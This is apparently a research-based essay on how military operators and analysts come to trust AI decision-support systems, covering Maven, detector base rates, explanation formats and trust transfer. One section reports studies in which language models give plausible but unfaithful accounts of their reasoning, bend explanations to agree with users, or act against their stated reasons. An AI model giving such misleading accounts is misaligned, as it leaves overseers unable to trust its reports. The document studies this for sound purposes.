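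The corps developed the software in 90-day cycles timed to coincide with exercises. Company engineers sat beside the soldiers, taught them to use the system and noted what the soldiers found useful or frustrating. Some of Palantir's engineers also deployed abroad with the corps. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the work on artillery, kept introducing companies to operators with a problem to solve and taught both sides how to work together. The contractor ECS Federal brought in some software companies and dropped others, and MORSE Corporation, another contractor, ran continuous tests.

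In one case, soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed and consulted the developers, who improved it for different weather conditions. Contacting the developers directly was faster than waiting for the next full 90-day cycle, by which time the season could have changed. While waiting for a fix, operators could also switch an algorithm off, and Probasco reports that they deliberately did so when they saw its accuracy falling.

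This attitude is more discriminating than their initial one, which one soldier summed up by saying the stuff didn't work. The new attitude resembles calibrated trust, though Probasco gives no figures for how often the operators were right to switch an algorithm off.

In this account, a colonel, company engineers and a test contractor shared the work of mediating between developers and operators, though nobody had the title of mediating analyst. Probasco credits the project's leaders with speaking three "languages", those of operations, technology and contracting. Contracting is easy to overlook, but someone who understands the contract may be able to get a company to correct a fault that an analyst could only ask it to correct.

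The corps is good evidence that this work can be done well, but weaker evidence of how much the work contributed to the project's success. The project also had flexible contracts, senior supporters and a commander who judged it by the efficiency of targeting rather than by whether it kept to a plan. Probasco chose the project because it had succeeded, and many of the people she interviewed had taken part in it. A comparison with a unit that had the same software but no engineers on the floor would give better evidence of the work's contribution.

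### NATO's Task Force Maven

NATO is trying to do on a larger scale what the corps did in one headquarters. Its Task Force Maven, led by the American colonel Arnel David, is responsible for introducing the alliance's version of the system. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* reports that NATO declared the system fully operational in August 2026, after exercises involving some 550 people. According to Forces News' *Nato wargame trains army of AI agents to counter Russian aggression*, NATO has doubled its number of software engineers to help introduce the system.

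David says that the generals and admirals support the change and that the resistance comes from the "frozen middle", officers of his own rank who would rather stick with PowerPoint. In Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, he calls this attitude dangerous but understandable. He may be right that much of it is habit. It also affects decision-support systems, because Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that the information these systems need is often in PowerPoint slides, where they can't easily use it.

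But a task force whose job is to spread a system has a motive to see all reluctance as habit. Some of these colonels may have seen the system fail, or may know that their units' data are out of date. A mediating analyst would ask them for examples before trying to persuade them. The articles don't say whether the new engineers do this, or how many work beside operators.

### A responsible AI officer in each unit

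In its report on the limits of decision support, CSET proposes a different post, a responsible AI officer in each military unit, modelled on the officers who run safety programmes and report accidents. The officer would pass on new information about AI systems, help colleagues understand them, record system flaws and user mistakes, and report incidents to a higher authority.

The responsible AI officer's duties overlap with those of a mediating analyst, but the analyst tries to make the system work for the unit, while the officer has to record the occasions when it didn't, including those that embarrass the unit. Operators can therefore take a complaint to the officer if the analyst has dismissed it.

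The comparison with accident reporting is weak in one respect, because a crashed aircraft is hard to overlook, but headquarters staff may not notice that a lorry has been mislabelled as a "launcher". An officer who waits for incidents will therefore record few of them and may conclude that the system is reliable. CSET also recommends that units be certified regularly and share performance figures with data scientists and testing experts. That would help to find unnoticed errors, provided that someone in the unit has collected the figures.

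### Whether the role is temporary

If operators learn to use a system by themselves, a headquarters may need mediating analysts only at the start. An experiment that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held in October 2007 gives this idea some support. *An Experimental Evaluation of Computational Techniques for Planning and Assessment* (Kott, Hansberger and colleagues, 2015) describes the experiment, which tested planning tools that simulated how a country's politics, economy and security would respond to different actions. Twenty-five people, ten with experience in civilian agencies and fifteen with military experience, trained for a week and then spent a week working on a plan for a real operation.

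Observers recorded who talked to whom and for how long. Over time, the planners relied less on the tools' support staff, which Kott and colleagues take as a sign that the planners were learning to use the tools. The paper doesn't give the size of the decline.

The planners' trust in the simulations stayed near the middle of the scale. Kott and colleagues conclude that the planners neither overtrusted nor distrusted the simulations. But a middling score doesn't show that their trust matched the simulations' accuracy, because nobody could compare the simulated effects with real ones during the experiment.

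The support staff became less necessary for operating the tools, but operating tools is only part of a mediating analyst's job. Much of the translation happened before the planners arrived. Experts at a workshop in April 2007 had disagreed about the causes of the conflict, and the project had built a model of each view. The planners used these models for two weeks and did not have to deal with a new season, enemy tactic or software update.

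The systems on an operations floor keep changing, as when the Pentagon replaced Maven's language model. Staff should need less help with menus and buttons as they gain experience, but someone has to repeat the local tests after every such change.

Pfaff and colleagues argue that the Army can't leave AI to a few specialists and that nearly everyone in the armed forces will need some understanding of AI and data. Operators with that knowledge could run simple tests themselves and give developers better reports. But they would still have their own work to do, so checking several hundred images without boxes should be left to someone with more time.

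A headquarters could track how its need for these analysts is changing by having them log the questions they receive. Questions about how to use the system should become less common. If error reports also become less common, the system may have improved, or operators may have stopped looking for errors.

### Weaknesses of the role

A mediating analyst can become a single point of failure. One analyst can't cover a headquarters that works day and night. If he misunderstands a complaint, the developer may correct the wrong fault, and neither side will notice if they communicate only through him. The 18th Airborne Corps reduced this danger by letting operators and engineers talk to each other directly. An analyst can still help by joining such conversations and keeping a written record of them, but the two sides no longer depend on him.

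The analyst may also have an interest in the system's success. Someone who has spent two years persuading a headquarters to use a detector has a reason to blame a week of poor results on bad luck. The interest is stronger for an engineer whose employer sells the software, and at the 18th Airborne Corps such engineers both taught the soldiers and collected their complaints. As partial safeguards, the corps had a separate test contractor and sometimes gave the same task to competing companies, so that a poor result counted against one company and not the whole project. But the tester was still a contractor on the same programme, which is a good reason to have an officer who reports to someone outside it. The analyst's interest also affects how much an operator should trust his endorsement.

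Dependence on contractors is harder to avoid. Pfaff and colleagues write that most of the expertise is in industry and universities, and companies increasingly run and maintain military systems. *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025), a British study based partly on interviews with defence practitioners, names private-sector involvement as one of the key issues for AI in battlefield command.

Probasco found that some companies worked on Maven at a loss or before they had a contract, which she treats as evidence of their commitment. It may be, but a company that loses money can also leave and take its engineers' knowledge of where the model fails. The armed forces can limit the damage if they own the test images and the error records.

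Contractors may also find it hard to speak frankly or be heard. Some told Probasco that government staff regarded them as "dirty contractors". Müller and colleagues recommend that integrators' contracts and standing reflect that safety depends on their work, and that headquarters hold regular discussions between integrators and users. Neither measure would protect a contractor completely, but scheduled meetings make it normal to raise problems.

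Analysts who serve in the military are easier to keep under its control, but they move to new posts. If an analyst needs six months to learn the system and the unit's work, and leaves after two years, someone who is still learning fills the post for a quarter of the time. Pfaff and colleagues found that the Army was also poor at tracking soldiers with technical skills. They propose new personnel-record codes for AI and data skills, posts that people with different specialities can fill, and possibly a technology corps that would send experts where the Army needs them most.

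Probasco suggests exceptions to the usual personnel rules for gifted leaders who are making good progress. This would preserve their knowledge for longer, but it would also make a headquarters more dependent on them. CSET's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive* (2026) notes the Pentagon's decision to make Maven a formal programme of record. That should make the software's future more secure, but it doesn't guarantee that a headquarters will have someone who knows how the software behaves there. When an analyst leaves, the successor needs the test images, the results and a dated list of known failures. Without them, the headquarters may not find out until next winter that its detector works poorly in snow.

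## How outputs are explained on the operations floor

Someone who knows how a detector behaves still has to explain that to the people who act on its outputs. Suppose a commander points at a yellow box labelled "launcher" and asks for an explanation. An analyst could give the label and its location, the satellite image, the shapes that influenced the software, or the detector's record in that area. All four replies may be true, but the wrong one won't help the commander decide whether to act.

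### Four questions about one output

| Question | Possible answer for one yellow box | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the system find? | A launcher beside a road, at a given grid reference | The operator and the commander |
| What data did it use? | One satellite image, taken at dawn through thin cloud | The developer and the operator in full; the commander needs the number and age of the sources |
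| Why did it give this output? | The long outline and its shadow counted most | Mainly the developer; the operator if it helps her to check |
| How often are such outputs right? | About one time in four in this area | All three, with more detail for the developer and the operator |

To correct the detector's faults, the developer needs to know why it gave an output. If the detector responds to roads because most launchers in the training pictures were on roads, the developer can add pictures of launchers elsewhere. The operator needs the image so that she can compare it with the label. The commander can't examine every image and depends more on the detector's record and on whether other sources agree.

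A display that highlights a vehicle's outline shows which part of the image counted towards the label. It doesn't show whether the label is right, though people easily read it that way. A detector that mistakes a lorry for a launcher may highlight the lorry just as neatly as it would a real launcher.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose an area has 1,000 vehicles, 20 of which are launchers. A detector flags 18 of the launchers and 49 of the other vehicles.

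| | Launchers | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flags, about 27 per cent, are correct. The detector finds 90 per cent of launchers and wrongly flags just 5 per cent of other vehicles, but launchers are so rare that false alarms still outnumber real finds, as in the earlier example of 1,000 sites.

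The screen might show a confidence score of 0.9 beside every flag even though only 27 per cent of the flags would be right. The detector's overall accuracy is even more misleading. It classifies 949 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, so a vendor could truthfully advertise an accuracy of about 95 per cent, although software that never flagged anything would score 98 per cent.

The share of correct flags also depends on how common launchers are in the area. At a missile base where 500 of 1,000 vehicles were launchers, the same detector would find 450 of them and wrongly flag 25 of the rest, so about 95 per cent of its flags would be right. A figure from an exercise with many launchers is therefore a poor guide to the share of correct flags on a road full of lorries.

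A flag is still useful, because it raises the chance that a vehicle is a launcher from 2 per cent to 27 per cent. A second source can raise it much further. Suppose a radar system has the same error rates as the detector, and its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. Of the 67 vehicles the detector flagged, the radar would also flag about 16 launchers and two or three other vehicles, so about 87 per cent of those flagged by both would be launchers. If the same decoy can fool both systems, the second flag raises the chance much less.

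War on the Rocks' *59 Percent Likely Hostile*, by a US military pilot and a data engineer, describes a hypothetical drone that gives a soldier a 59 per cent probability that three men nearby are hostile. One soldier might treat this as a coin toss and another as near certainty. The article recommends teaching soldiers about probability, so that they remember the 41 cases in 100 in which such a group is not hostile. This would help only if someone had checked the score itself, because even a well-trained soldier would otherwise be relying on a number that could be wrong.

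### Two sentences for the commander

An analyst reporting one of the 67 flags could say:

"The detector has flagged this vehicle as a launcher, but in this area only about one in four of its flags is right. Nobody has confirmed it yet from the image or another source, and a second satellite pass would take two hours."

This gives the commander the detector's track record instead of its score, followed by what people have checked and how long it would take to learn more. If an imagery analyst has already confirmed the label, the one-in-four figure no longer applies, and the report should give the analyst's judgement and reasons.

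Analysts who leave out uncertainty when they explain an output can also weaken their position. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* describes experts who used technology to present pictures of the future. Some presented these pictures too directly, which made the future look so certain that their audience saw no need for expert guidance.

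### What senior British officials wanted to know

The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for British ministers, and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ asked the Alan Turing Institute how analysts should report intelligence that AI has helped to produce. The resulting paper, *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), is based on interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. The researchers also ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed a threat to an election, using invented outputs from a plausible classification system.

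The officials examined these outputs much more critically than they would usually examine intelligence. They trusted AI more to detect an event than to establish its cause. They would let an AI finding start an investigation, but would not take high-stakes action on it alone. All of them were uneasy about models that nobody could interpret, and they wanted support from sources people could understand. Only a minority asked how developers had trained and tested the model or how it had performed.

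Officials with technical knowledge led the discussion, and others struggled to follow. One participant, who knew little about AI, "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision". Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend giving every reader an assessment in plain language, with technical annexes available on request. Officials could also have a short expert briefing just before an important meeting.

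Hughes and colleagues want a standard vocabulary for the limits of AI and guidance on when to mention AI. Most participants thought analysts usually only needed to state in a final report that they had used AI, because the analyst who writes the report is responsible for accounting for error rates. Too much detail about a tool might lead readers to give it more weight than other sources.

The analyst would first reduce the technical measures to two, the model's accuracy and its past consistency, and then combine these into one rating of statistical confidence. That rating would help her choose a term from the Probability Yardstick, the standard British scale of words such as "likely", and write the accompanying statement of confidence. The aim is to spare busy readers from interpreting statistics. Hughes and colleagues recall evidence to Britain's Covid-19 inquiry that Boris Johnson, when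 prime minister, struggled with scientific terms and graphs.

A single rating is easy to read, but it can hide the figure that matters. If "accuracy" means the share of all vehicles that the detector classifies correctly, the launcher detector scores 95 per cent and gets a reassuring rating, although nearly three-quarters of its flags are wrong. The analyst should instead use the share of flags that are correct. Putting that share into words may still mislead. The Yardstick uses "unlikely" for chances of roughly 25 to 35 per cent, and a commander who hears that a flagged vehicle is unlikely to be a launcher may dismiss it, even though it is about 13 times as likely to be one as a vehicle picked at random. The analyst can avoid this problem by giving the chance as "about one in four".

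The study covers strategic decisions and explicitly excludes operational and tactical ones. It used one scenario with 16 officials, who may have been more careful than usual because researchers were watching. A briefing before a meeting suits a minister better than a commander whose target is about to drive away. Layered reporting would work in both settings if the commander's staff can open the image and the test results from the same screen.

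### The British defence laboratory's guide for analysts

*Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), an informal guide from the British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), covers analysts' daily work with AI systems. Some analysts compared this work to "baby-sitting a narrow-minded genius".

According to the guide, analysts can decide sooner whether an answer is useful if they can see what a system is doing and how. They usually compare the answer with other sources, which teaches them about the system as well as the world. If they can't see how the system reached the answer, they trust it less and the work slows down. AI can cut the time a decision takes from weeks to minutes, but analysts then spend some of the time saved working out where the answer came from. Dstl counts this time as a contribution to better decisions, though a headquarters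 that measures only how fast the software responds would leave it out.

The guide also shows that naming a data source may not be enough. Police records, for example, leave out most of the crimes that officers prevent by talking to people, so software that learns from those records is trained on incomplete data. Similarly, a map of enemy sightings may partly show where patrols went. An operator needs to know who collected the data, when, and why.

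Dstl distinguishes puzzles, which have an answer that someone can check (such as the location of a tank), from mysteries, which don't (such as a country's foreign policy in ten years' time). For a mystery, nobody can calculate how often similar outputs were right, as they can for launchers, so an explanation has to rely more on the data and the argument.

The guide draws on observation, conversations with analysts and earlier research. It reports that controlled experiments were less helpful than hoped, because real intelligence work often has no known right answer. The guide's claim that transparency saves time is therefore plausible, but comes without supporting measurements.

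### Four kinds of explanation compared

| Kind of explanation | What the operator sees | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | The satellite image or the original report | Whether the evidence supports the output |
| Highlighted features | Colours over the parts of the image that counted most | Whether the software responded to the vehicle or to the road |
| Similar past examples | Training pictures that resemble this one | Whether the software has learned from comparable cases |
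| Written reasons | A paragraph that justifies the label | Whether the argument contains a mistake |

Most experiments that compare ways of explaining AI outputs test civilians on quiz questions, puzzles or news stories. The results indicate how people read explanations, but not how often an imagery analyst will catch an error.

#### Source data

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 Americans difficult factual questions together with a chatbot's answers. When the answers came without sources or reasons, participants agreed with 78 per cent of the wrong ones. Links to sources lowered that figure to 68 per cent and raised agreement with correct ones from 67 to 73 per cent. But 189 of the 308 never opened a source. When the chatbot was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37 per cent of the time, compared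 with 24 per cent for those who did not.

People look at the data more often when it is easy to reach. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people whether to use an AI system's verdicts on eight claims or do more research. The two documents behind each verdict were one click away in the same window, and almost two-thirds of participants opened both for every claim. Written reasons seemed to make people less likely to open the documents. Without reasons, 83 per cent of participants opened them all, compared with 55 to 57 per cent of those given reasons. The reasons made no significant difference to how often people accepted either correct or incorrect verdicts.

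*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports two online experiments on citations that link a chatbot's claims to the underlying data. The citations tended to make correct claims seem more accurate in one experiment and incorrect claims seem less accurate in the other. A headquarters would want both effects, but the experiments measured how accurate the claims seemed to people, not what people did in response.

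#### Highlighted features and similar examples

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked 100 people to find the missing part of visual patterns. Some saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced it, written reasons, or the probability the AI assigned to each option. None of these additions made people significantly more accurate than the answer alone. Highlighting has a further weakness in detection software, because it directs attention to what the software has flagged and not to a launcher it has missed.

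Showing similar training examples could help an analyst who has a snowy image and sees that the closest examples all come from a desert. According to DAIS's *Achieving Rapid Trust of Adaptable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a summary of British and American defence research, users preferred examples for images and sound, and highlighted words for text. This preference doesn't show that either kind of explanation helps users catch more errors. Warren and colleagues cite earlier work in which neither examples nor highlighting did much to help people judge whether claims were true. The evidence that examples help is therefore weak, even though imagery analysts might like them best.

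#### Written reasons

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding written reasons to a chatbot's answers raised participants' agreement with right answers from 67 to 78 per cent. It also raised agreement with wrong answers from 78 to 83 per cent when the reasons were consistent with the answer, but lowered it to 70 per cent when they contradicted it. In one such contradiction, the chatbot stated that over two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put only about half of them there.

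Reasons helped much more in another study by Cohen and colleagues, in which 80 people answered logic questions from the American law school entrance test. The AI got 60 per cent of the questions right. People who saw only its answers got 48.5 per cent right, while those who also read its reasons got 72.5 per cent, better than the AI itself. They corrected 47.5 per cent of its mistakes, compared with 27.5 per cent without reasons. In the visual puzzles, people with written reasons corrected only 16 per cent of the AI's mistakes, the lowest rate of any group, though the differences between groups could be due to chance.

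On an operations floor, written reasons may help more with a supply plan or a legal argument than with a label on an image, probably because a reader can follow a verbal argument and find the faulty step. To check a sentence about a picture, the reader has to compare it with the picture.

### Why a chatbot's account of its reasons may be wrong

A language model generates its answer in small pieces, each of which depends on the text before it. If an operator asks why it ranked a site first, it generates the explanation in the same way. This process does not guarantee that the explanation describes the calculations behind the ranking.

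Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes how a model reached its output, and plausible if it sounds reasonable. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) cites work by Turpin and colleagues, who added irrelevant cues to questions and found that these could bias a model's written reasoning. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model may produce a coherent but misleading explanation because it tends to agree with the user.

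An impressive explanation is not a sign of good judgement. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), researchers had six leading models guess which text a teenager had written, then revealed the answer and asked them to explain their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, which mentioned stereotyping in 68 of 114 sessions. In one set of sessions, it also had the lowest accuracy of the six and the highest stated confidence.

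These explanations still contain some information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps to predict its answers to similar questions. For the best models, explanations corrected about a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong. But some explanations were highly misleading. In a driving dilemma, one model changed its decision when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, a change that did not fit its explanation.

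An analyst can run a similar test. Suppose an assistant ranks a site first and gives fresh tyre tracks in a patrol report as the reason. The analyst deletes the mention of the tracks and repeats the question several times, because the answers can vary. If the site still comes first, either the tracks were not the reason or the other evidence was enough without them.

Operators have no time during a shift to test how a model reached its answer, but they can check the facts it gives as reasons, such as whether a patrol really reported tracks. Kim and colleagues treat a chatbot's reasons as arguments for its answer rather than an account of how the model reached it. True and relevant facts can support a decision even if they had no influence on the model, but they don't show how it will rank the next site.

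### Better calibration or more acceptance

Researchers disagree about whether explanations help people tell right outputs from wrong ones or just make them accept more of both. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with over 1,500 people, in which explanations made participants more likely to accept an AI's decisions, even wrong ones. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed predictions more often when the predictions came with a neutral explanation, but the most persuasive explanations had less effect.

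The best evidence for calibration comes from studies in which people learned over time how a system behaves. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reports a study from a US research programme on explainable AI. Participants played a version of the strategy game StarCraft II with an AI helper that was good in some situations and bad in others, and they could choose when to use it. Explanations improved both their understanding of the helper and their results. In JED's *FTCN Replay*, Jeff Druce of the defence contractor Charles River Analytics reports that explanations in his team's studies also helped people use AI agents in the right situations. Druce develops such explanations, so he has an interest in the result.

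The two groups of studies are mostly about different things. The game players learned where the helper was weak and could use that knowledge in the next round, whereas a paragraph defending one answer gives the reader a reason to accept it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, but that explanations could help when they showed where the person's reasoning differed from the model's.

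Information about a system's record doesn't always change behaviour either. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes two studies with different results. In a 2008 defence study of software that helps soldiers tell friend from enemy, people who knew how reliable the software was relied on it more than people who didn't know. In a 1994 study, such information improved people's estimates of a system's reliability but had little effect on whether they took its advice.

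An overall score can't settle the dispute, since it may rise only because people accept more advice, right or wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate at which people followed right advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. People overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The overall score improved, but the paper warns against concluding that people became better at recognising errors. The same doubt applies to the Israeli experiment, in which more detailed information closed the gap between human and machine sources.

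Accepting more outputs does little harm if most of them are right, but most of the launcher detector's flags are wrong. If an explanation made an analyst 5 percentage points more likely to accept any flag, she would accept about one more real launcher and two or three more false alarms among the 67 flags.

### What time pressure changes

Explanations take time to read. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how long people took to make a final decision after seeing an AI's suggestion. They took 1.9 times as long with highlighted features as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with text. If an analyst needs 10 seconds per flag without an explanation, she would get through 67 flags in about 11 minutes. At the same ratio, she would need about 45 minutes with text explanations.

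People in that study also took about half as long when the AI agreed with their first answer. That is reasonable if agreement makes an answer more likely to be right, but it means people give an explanation the least attention when they and the AI have made the same mistake.

Under time pressure, people tend to rely more on the machine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in pathology, the study of tissue samples, that measured how far 28 participants moved from their own estimates towards the AI's. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), the average rose from 0.48 without a time limit to 0.54 with one. The change is small, but *Offloading Score* (2026) lists seven other studies in which time pressure made people rely more on external tools.

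In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who deliberated longer rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the correct advice. The extra time may not have caused either result, since people may take longer over cases they find difficult.

Time pressure weakens both sides' hopes for explanations. An operator with only seconds can't follow an argument closely enough to find its flaw, so a fluent paragraph may do little more than reassure her. She may not open the source data either. Participants in the study by Warren and colleagues had five minutes for each claim, while Sankar's figures for Maven imply 14 seconds per strike.

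One option is to show information without a recommendation. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in emergency medicine, cites an earlier result that people thought more deeply about an AI's explanations when no recommendation came with them. An imagery analyst could get a similar benefit by looking at the picture before the label appears, though that adds a step to every image.

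According to Dstl's guide, experienced people in emergencies, such as firefighters, seldom weigh probabilities. They recognise a situation as similar to one they have met before, and then imagine how a response would turn out. Training on a detector's real mistakes prepares operators to judge its outputs in this way. A headquarters can also display the detector's local record beside the label, such as "18 of 67 right in this area". Analysts can work this out before the shift begins, and it takes about as long to read as a confidence score.

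## Whether trust in people carries over to the system's outputs

An operator with a few seconds for each label can't study an explanation, but she can ask the analyst at the next desk whether the label looks right. If he says yes and she accepts the label because she trusts him, her trust in a person has extended to a software output, which is called trust transfer. Researchers can observe whether this happens, but whether it is reasonable depends on how much evidence his answer provides about the output. This matters even if people can only trust other people and merely rely on machines, because the operator still has to decide whether to act on the label.

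### Other people's influence in the intelligence incidents

Dorton reexamined the 30 incidents from US intelligence work for the influence of people other than the user, and found 27 cases in which somebody else's dealings with the system had changed the user's trust in it. Of these, 17 took place before the user worked with the system, 7 during use and 3 afterwards.

| When | What affected the user's trust | Cases |
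|---|---|---|
| Before use | Whether users or subject experts took part in development | 10 |
| Before use | How well people labelled, selected or entered the data | 7 |
| During use | Whether people who were not using the AI confirmed its output | 4 |
| During use | Colleagues who could no longer recognise the system's errors | 2 |
| During use | A technical expert close at hand | 1 |
| After use | Colleagues who misused the outputs, or whose use of them was unclear | 2 |
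| After use | The lack of any way to send feedback to the developers | 1 |

One interviewee said that the developers "knew the math behind it" but could not translate it for the users. Another lost trust in a model because the analysts who labelled its training data varied in skill and were not allowed to answer "I don't know". A third trusted a system more because they could "yell across the hallway" for help. In one of the four cases of confirmation, a different intelligence cell established that a threat the AI had identified was in the area.

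Most models treat trust as a relationship between one user and one system in a particular environment. They make the user's trust, T, depend on factors such as performance and explainability, which Dorton writes as v₁ to vₘ. Dorton's model adds a second set, h₁ to hₙ, for the ways in which other people deal with the system:

T ~ f(v₁, …, vₘ, h₁, …, hₙ)

The formula is a reminder to look beyond the user and the machine. It can't predict anyone's trust, because it doesn't specify how much each factor counts. Dorton calls the model a "folk theory" and thinks it is still far too simple.

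Dorton also doubts whether all 27 cases belong in the second set. If people feed a system bad data, the user may only be noticing a sign of poor performance, a factor the older models already include. This doubt seems right for several themes. A user who learns that the labellers had to guess has learned something about the model, whatever she thinks of the labellers. Likewise, having the expert across the hallway is evidence that someone will fix faults quickly.

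The 27 cases are also weaker evidence of trust transfer than they may appear. Dorton was looking for influences beyond endorsements and reputation, so the count was not meant to measure how often a colleague's recommendation changed someone's mind. The cases of confirmation are the closest to trust transfer, but in those the other people had reached their conclusions without using the AI.

### How a teammate's trust spreads

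Erengin, Briker and De Jong (2025), in *You, Me, and the AI*, tested a teammate's influence more directly. They expected an employee to trust an AI more when a human teammate trusted it, if the employee trusted the teammate. In their first study, an online experiment, people with work experience judged the trustworthiness of an AI without a physical body. In the second, they gave participants an incentive and observed how they behaved towards an AI with a physical body. In both studies the teammate's trust in the AI strongly predicted the employee's. The link disappeared when employees considered the teammate less trustworthy.

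The link between a teammate's trust in the AI and an employee's own trust disappeared when the employee had doubts about the teammate. This is good evidence that trust in the AI passes from one person to another. A particular concern in an observational study is that two people who work with the same AI might both trust it only because both have seen it do well. In that case the link should have remained despite the employee's doubts, since both would still have seen the same performance. The studies measured how much people trusted the AI, not whether that trust was justified.

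Interview findings are similar. For *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 36 people who had worked in three-member teams that included AI. Some had a teammate, human or AI, who spread trust in or distrust of an AI member. A teammate who seemed trustworthy could speed up the spread of either attitude.

Trust carried over from people is probably only a small part of why people trust a system. *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (2026) reports interviews with researchers about what made them trust an AI tool's outputs. The researchers mostly talked about accuracy, explanations and their own experience with the tool. Two mentioned verification by experts or people they trusted, and one of those two also mentioned recommendations from trusted people. Someone can recommend a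 tool without having checked any of the outputs it will later produce, though recommendation and verification can feel alike to the person who receives them.

A stranger's opinion seems to have a different effect. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) describes two experiments, with 428 and 516 participants, who judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. All participants saw an AI's recommendation, and some also saw a second opinion that supposedly came from another online worker. People who always received second opinions followed fewer of the AI's wrong recommendations but also rejected more of its right ones. In the first experiment, their accuracy did not change significantly, but they took longer.

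The results were similar when Lu and colleagues attributed the second opinion to another AI. Participants evidently responded to the opinion itself and hardly at all to its source, much as the West Point cadets barely distinguished between human and AI advisers. An anonymous online worker has no reputation with the participant, so the participant had no trust to transfer. Staff on an operations floor know each other, so the studies with teammates are a better guide to what happens there.

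### Trusting AI because one distrusts people

Distrust of people can also make AI more attractive. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, call this "deferred trust". They studied 55 psychology and nursing students at a Colombian university, with an average age of 19. For each of 30 everyday scenarios, the students chose a chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest as their guide. The questions ranged from when the light bulb was invented to what to do about a desire for revenge.

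Across all scenarios, the students chose an adult 35 per cent of the time and the chatbot 28 per cent. In nine scenarios, mainly factual ones, they chose the chatbot 74 per cent of the time. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas built models to predict who would choose the chatbot in three scenarios where it was the most popular choice. Students who had reported less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose it.

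The models predicted individual choices poorly, scoring between 0.54 and 0.63 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They scored between 0.86 and 0.88 on average precision, the measure Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas emphasise, but guessing would score about 0.74 on it because 74 per cent of students chose the chatbot in the nine scenarios. The study is exploratory, and none of its scenarios involved military work.

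These students were choosing between advisers, and no person vouched for the chatbot's answers, so their behaviour is compatible with Erengin and colleagues' finding that a distrusted teammate's view of the AI no longer had any influence. If both tendencies occurred in a headquarters, an officer who had stopped trusting the intelligence section might rely more on the detector and pay less attention when the section warned that the detector was wrong.

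### From trusting the analyst to trusting the output

So people do sometimes trust a system because they trust a person. The reasoning that would justify this is short:

1. I trust the analyst.
2. The analyst vouches for this output.
3. So I should trust this output.

*Living in an Impossible World* (Christianson, 2013) describes how similar reasoning can fail even though nobody lies. Bob takes his car to Carol's garage, gets excellent service and recommends it to Alice, who trusts his advice. But Carol looks after Bob's car so well because she wants to go out with him, and Alice gets a worse deal. An analyst could be in Bob's position if the system's developers sit beside her and fix every fault within the hour. Her praise would be sincere and true at her desk, but wrong for a headquarters with no developers on site.

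Christianson, a computer scientist, points out that reliance passes along a chain in a way that trust does not. If Alice relies on Bob and Bob relies on Carol, then Alice relies on Carol whether she knows it or not. A commander who acts on an analyst's report may likewise be relying on a detector nobody has mentioned. *Why isn't trust transitive?*, an earlier work on computer security, describes the same danger, that one party can in effect add to what another party trusts.

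The argument needs three further premises: the analyst could tell right outputs of this kind from wrong ones, she checked this one in some way that did not just repeat the system's answer, and she was free to reject it. Any of these may be false even if the analyst is honest.

#### What an endorsement is worth

Suppose a system produces 100 outputs, 70 of them right, and two equally honest analysts review them all. Both endorse 90 per cent of the right outputs. One analyst compares every label with the image and endorses only 20 per cent of the wrong outputs. The other tends to repeat the system's label and endorses 90 per cent of the wrong outputs.

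| | Right outputs endorsed | Wrong outputs endorsed | Endorsed outputs that are right | Refused outputs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst who checks | 63 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 63 of 69 (91%) | 7 of 31 (23%) |
| Analyst who repeats | 63 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 63 of 90 (70%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |

The same result follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. For the analyst who checks, the probability that an endorsed output is right is

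(0.7 × 0.9) ÷ (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.91

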